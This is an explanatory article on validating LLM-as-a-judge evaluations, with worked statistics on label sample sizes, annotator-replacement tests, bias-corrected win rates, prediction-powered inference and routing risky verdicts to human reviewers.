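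For the test, the team draws another 400 questions at random from the same weeks as the 4,000. Choosing interesting cases by hand would distort the result. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of routine questions and 60% of refund disputes, and disputes make up 5% of all questions. A sample with equal numbers of each would show 75% agreement, but the real figure is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%. The team can still label extra disputes to study them, as long as it weights the results by how common each kind of question is.

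*Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which outputs people should label to estimate a judge's reliability. Careful selection could reduce the number of labels needed, but the calculations below assume a random sample.

### What 50, 100 or 400 labels can show

If the judge agrees with people on a share p of n labelled pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

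margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an observed agreement of 80%, this gives:

| Labelled pairs | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 69% to 91% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 76% to 84% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. With 50 labels, the team couldn't distinguish a judge that gets one pair in ten wrong from one that gets three in ten wrong. Having three people label the same 100 pairs makes each label more reliable, but the sample is still only 100 pairs.

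The team uses both approaches. Ana, Ben and Carla all label the same 100 pairs, with the majority deciding, and divide the other 300 among themselves. These are the results:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 153 | 27 | 180 |
| People pick B | 55 | 165 | 220 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

The judge agrees with people on 318 of 400 pairs, or 79.5% (a kappa of 0.59). It is more accurate when people prefer A (153 of 180 pairs, or 85%) than when they prefer B (165 of 220, or 75%).

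### Could the judge replace one of the labellers?

An agreement of 79.5% doesn't show whether the judge is good enough, because the three workers also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a model represents a group of people about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three people, and they suggest using 50 to 100 items.

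The test leaves out one person at a time. With Ana left out, it checks how well her label and the judge's label each match those of Ben and Carla. If both of them chose B, for instance, and the judge did too but Ana chose A, the judge is closer on that pair. If Ben and Carla disagreed, Ana and the judge each match one of them, which counts as equal. The results for the 100 shared pairs might be:

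| Person left out | Judge closer | Person closer | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 9 | 83 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| Carla | 3 | 9 | 88 |

The nine pairs in the third column are the same each time. On these pairs, all three people agreed and the judge picked the other version.

The next step allows for the cost saved by using a model. Carla is at least as close as the judge on 97% of pairs, and the judge is at least as close as Carla on 91%, a gap of 6 points. Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure. They used 0.2 when the people were experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, since experts cost more to replace. A t-test then checks whether the gap is reliably smaller than the allowance:

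t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is the average gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps across pairs, and n is the number of pairs. For Carla, with the allowance for experts, t = (0.06 − 0.2) / (0.343 / 10) = −4.1. An average gap this far below the allowance would be very unlikely by chance, so the judge "wins" against Carla.

After repeating this for each person and correcting for the number of tests, the researcher counts the judge's wins. A judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. The team's judge passes with an allowance of 0.2, where it wins against all three people, and with 0.1, where it wins against two. With 0.05, it wins against nobody and fails. A win means only that the judge isn't worse than the person by more than the allowance. The team should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

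#### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models couldn't process images, so only four took the last two tasks. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt:

| Task | People | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
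| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| How two associated words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
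| Better of two conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract figures | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval. With that result, nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed using some prompt. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, which is the closest to the support team's task.

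Disagreement among the human experts may partly explain that failure. The MT-Bench experts agreed only 66% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge is less likely to pass when people disagree, because it is hard to tell who matches an inconsistent group better. They also warn that someone could recruit weak annotators so that a model easily beats them. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore also report how well the annotators agreed.

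#### When different people label different items

The test assumes that the same people label all the items, which is difficult when staff work in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items. For each item, it draws three labels, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement within the group changes. It repeats this over many random resamples of the items.

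By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the workers' agreement is 0.65 on a scale similar to kappa, their disagreement is 0.35, so agreement may fall by at most 0.035, to 0.615. The model passes if the drop stays within this limit in at least 95% of the resamples.

With step-by-step reasoning, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With each model's best prompting method, the share rose to 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets. About 100 items were often enough.

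One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether passing was related to accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is under 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. A team that asks people only which reply is "better" may get labels too inconsistent to test any judge.

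### Correcting the win rate

A judge that could replace a labeller can still pick the wrong version. The support team's judge passes, but it picks A on 52% of the labelled pairs, while people prefer B on 55%. Its error rate is within the allowance, but more of its mistakes favour A than B.

If the team knows how large the lean is, it can correct for it with the formula that corrects the share of outputs a judge accepts. A's true wins take the place of good outputs and B's take the place of bad ones, so the two rates are 85% and 75%. A's true win rate, w, is then

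w = (0.53 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.60 ≈ 0.47

The correction reverses the result and puts B ahead. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval. The 85% and 75% are themselves uncertain because they come from only 180 and 220 labelled pairs. Including this uncertainty increases the margin of error from 1.5 points to about 7, so A's true win rate could be anywhere from 40% to 54%. After the correction, we no longer have a reason to keep A, but we can't conclude that B is better. The paper also proposes an adaptive way to divide up the labelling to shorten the interval.

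#### When the error rates change

The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new data as on the labelled sample. Suppose the team had taken its 85% and 75% from an earlier comparison, with an older version B. The new B explains its answers more clearly, and the judge now recognises 85% of its true wins instead of 75%. The correct calculation would then be

(0.53 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.54

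A is actually better, so relying on the old error rates would lead the team to switch to a worse assistant. The team couldn't detect the problem from the 4,000 verdicts, because the judge still prefers A 53% of the time.

A judge's error rates can also change when the mix of questions changes. If the judge is poor at refund disputes and these become more common after the holidays, its overall error rates rise even though it handles each kind of question as well as before. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* allows for this unevenness, but a user still needs some idea of how good the judge is on each kind of question.

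According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a judge's error rates can in principle be reused for new models, but only if users assume that the judge treats every model's outputs alike. Length bias, style bias and self-preference are reasons to doubt that assumption. The safest way to check is to collect a small batch of new labels for each comparison.

### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

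The correction takes the judge's error rates from the team's labels, but it doesn't use the fact that people preferred B on 55% of the labelled pairs.

Prediction-powered inference uses both. It starts with the human result on the labelled pairs, then adjusts it according to whether the judge's verdicts suggest that the labelled pairs were unusual:

estimate = h + λ × (J − j)

Here h is the share of labelled pairs on which people picked A (45%), j is the share on which the judge picked A in the same pairs (52%), and J is the judge's share on the other 4,000 pairs (53%). The judge picked A slightly more often on the larger set, so the labelled pairs may be slightly less favourable to A than the others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 45 + (53 − 52) = 46%.

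The judge's bias towards A cancels out because it affects both J and j. The weight λ controls the judge's influence, and a refinement called PPI++ sets it to make the estimate as precise as possible. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to people's would get a weight of about 0, so the estimate would use only the human labels. For the team's judge, the best weight is about 0.54.

| Method | A's win rate | Margin of error |
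|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 53% | ±1.5 points, ignoring its mistakes |
| Correction from error rates | 47% | ±7.0 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 45% | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 46% | ±4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.54 | 45.5% | ±4.0 points |

The last row puts A's true win rate between 41.5% and 49.5%, so the team can choose B with reasonable confidence. But B's lead might be very small, so if B cost much more to run, the team would want more labels before switching.

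Correcting for the judge's error rates gives a less precise estimate here than ignoring the judge. Its main advantage is that the team could reuse the error rates for version C, if they still hold. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each comparison, and those labels must come from a random sample of the same kind of questions, or the judge's bias may not cancel out.

#### How many labels can a judge save?

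The 4,000 verdicts reduced the margin from 4.9 points to 4.0, which the team could also have achieved by labelling about 190 more pairs. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would not have helped much more. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, n labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − r²)

labels. The team's judge has a correlation of about 0.6, so its 400 labels can never be worth more than about 625. With a correlation of 0.9, they could be worth about 2,100.

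High correlations are hardest to get when the evaluated model is as good as the judge. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge that marks each answer right or wrong makes 10 mistakes. If the judge made them by accepting every answer, its marks would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. At best, it rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Then r² is 0.44, and each label used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 labels used without it.

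Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a general version of this limit in 2024. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The limit applies to estimates of how often a model is right, so a judge may still be useful for other things, such as finding likely mistakes.

### Panels of judges

Version B is now in use, and the team wants to catch bad replies before customers see them. This requires knowing which replies are bad, which even an accurate overall win rate doesn't show. The team could ask several judges and follow the majority.

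If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But suppose the retailer changed its policy on international returns last week, and none of the judges knows about it. If 12% of questions depend on the new policy and all five judges get them wrong, the majority can be right at most 88% of the time, even if the team adds more judges that don't know about the change.

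*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) calls this "correlation collapse". The panel looks confident because its members agree, but their agreement comes from a shared bias. Overlapping training data and similar preference training could both cause that bias.

Averaging scores from different models still worked better than averaging several runs of one model when Apollo Research (2026) had models score the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. Many of the records contained failures the researchers had inserted. Some judges were consistently stricter than others, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more severe scores than Claude Sonnet and Opus. If a team sends every reply above a certain severity to a person, replacing the judge could therefore change how many replies people read.

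#### Choosing and weighting the judges

If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, averaging the scores of k judges reduces random error only as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges would. With r = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This keeps several near-copies of one model from outvoting the rest. But two judges can also agree because both are right, and it takes human labels to tell shared skill from shared mistakes.

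In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose a different panel of judges for each text. For each of ten judges, they train a predictor that uses features such as the text's length, complexity and topic to estimate whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. The judges predicted to be most reliable then score the text, and those with higher predicted reliability get more weight. On summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, these panels matched people's rankings better than single judges or fixed panels did. Performance improved as panels grew to about five to eight judges, then fell slightly.

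The predictors learn from texts that people have already scored, so they suit a company with a large collection of labels better than a team with 400. They could also fail on questions about the new returns policy if the training data included nothing similar.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Instead of trying to make the panel right every time, the team can have people check the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong. Ba and colleagues rank verdicts by risk without using any human labels. Their score combines three signals:

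- how far the panel is from a clear preference
- how uncertain individual judges are, or how much their confidence conflicts with what the other judges' verdicts would predict
- how much the verdicts change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes

Each signal becomes a percentile, from 0 for the least worrying cases to 1 for the most worrying. With percentiles u, c and s,

risk = 1 − ((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s))^(1/3)

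The risk score gives one strong warning more weight than an average would. For example, a reply with percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 gets a risk of 0.69, while the average of the three is 0.6.

The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong on each of five benchmarks, overall and in the half with the lowest risk:

| Benchmark | Judges | All verdicts | Lowest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
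| MMLU (academic questions) | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| LLMEval² (mixed tasks) | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |

On HaluEval, if people reviewed the riskier half of the outputs and corrected every mistake, the overall error rate would fall from 19.4% to about 4%. The score is less helpful for preferences. On Chatbot Arena, about one in five verdicts differed from the voter's choice even in the safer half, though many of those differences may be matters of taste.

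Simpler methods did almost as well on some benchmarks. On HaluEval, the best of them had an error rate of 8.1% in the lowest-risk half, compared with 7.9% for the full score. The full method also needs the probability that a judge assigned to each possible verdict, and according to Norman and colleagues, most of the providers in their study don't supply these probabilities. The support team could start with simpler warning signs, such as disagreement between judges or a verdict that changes when the answers swap places. Verdicts that the team's software can't read should also go to people. In the study of feedback on student programs, AICET reports that about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing.

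People should also check a random sample of the verdicts that look safe, because disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make, such as the invalid comments that all 14 judges in that study missed.

These random checks also provide new labels for estimating how good the assistant is overall. The doubtful cases can't provide that estimate on their own, because the team chose them for being difficult and the judge's error rate on them will be much higher than usual.

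### Two checklists

Norman and colleagues propose five checks to make before using a judge. Google published guidance with three parts in October 2026, which Lagonsin describes. They overlap only partly:

| | Five checks | Google's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Treat a chance-corrected figure as the main result | Use chance-corrected measures against expert verdicts |
| Repeated runs | At least three, at temperature 0 with saved replies turned off | Several, checking how much the scores vary |
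| Order of answers | Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias | Names it as a known bias |
| Breadth | Use at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness | Use separate judges for separate criteria, and at least two different models |
| Combined check | If repeatability is above 0.95, make sure position bias is below 0.10 | None |

Google's guidance gives a more useful reason to repeat a verdict. Large differences between the repeated verdicts suggest that the rubric is ambiguous, which the team can fix. Norman and colleagues' check at temperature 0 is less informative about a judge that the team will run at a higher temperature.

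The five checks are more specific about order, but a limit of 0.10 is generous for a close comparison. A judge with that much position bias could pick the first answer 60% of the time when two versions are equally good. If version A always came first, the bias could add about 10 points to its win rate, which was only 3 points above 50%. Showing the judge both orders removes this advantage from the total, so the team should do so even if the judge passes.

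The five checks don't cover length bias, because Norman and colleagues found very little of it. But controlled rewrites still change some judges' verdicts, so the team should test for length bias separately if one version writes much longer replies.

Google also suggests that agreement between different models can help teams notice declining quality without immediate human review. Comparing judges can reveal that one has changed, but it would miss a mistake they all share.

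Neither list, as described, covers how many labels to collect or how to correct a win rate. Two public benchmarks also can't show how a judge handles one retailer's returns policy. A judge could pass every check and still have the uneven error rates that made version A look better.

The results can also go out of date. Norman and colleagues ran their tests within five weeks and note that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it. The support team can rerun the judge on its 400 labelled pairs every month. If agreement falls well below 79.5%, the judge or its settings have probably changed, since the replies and the human labels are the same. To check how well the judge handles new kinds of questions, the team would still need new labels.
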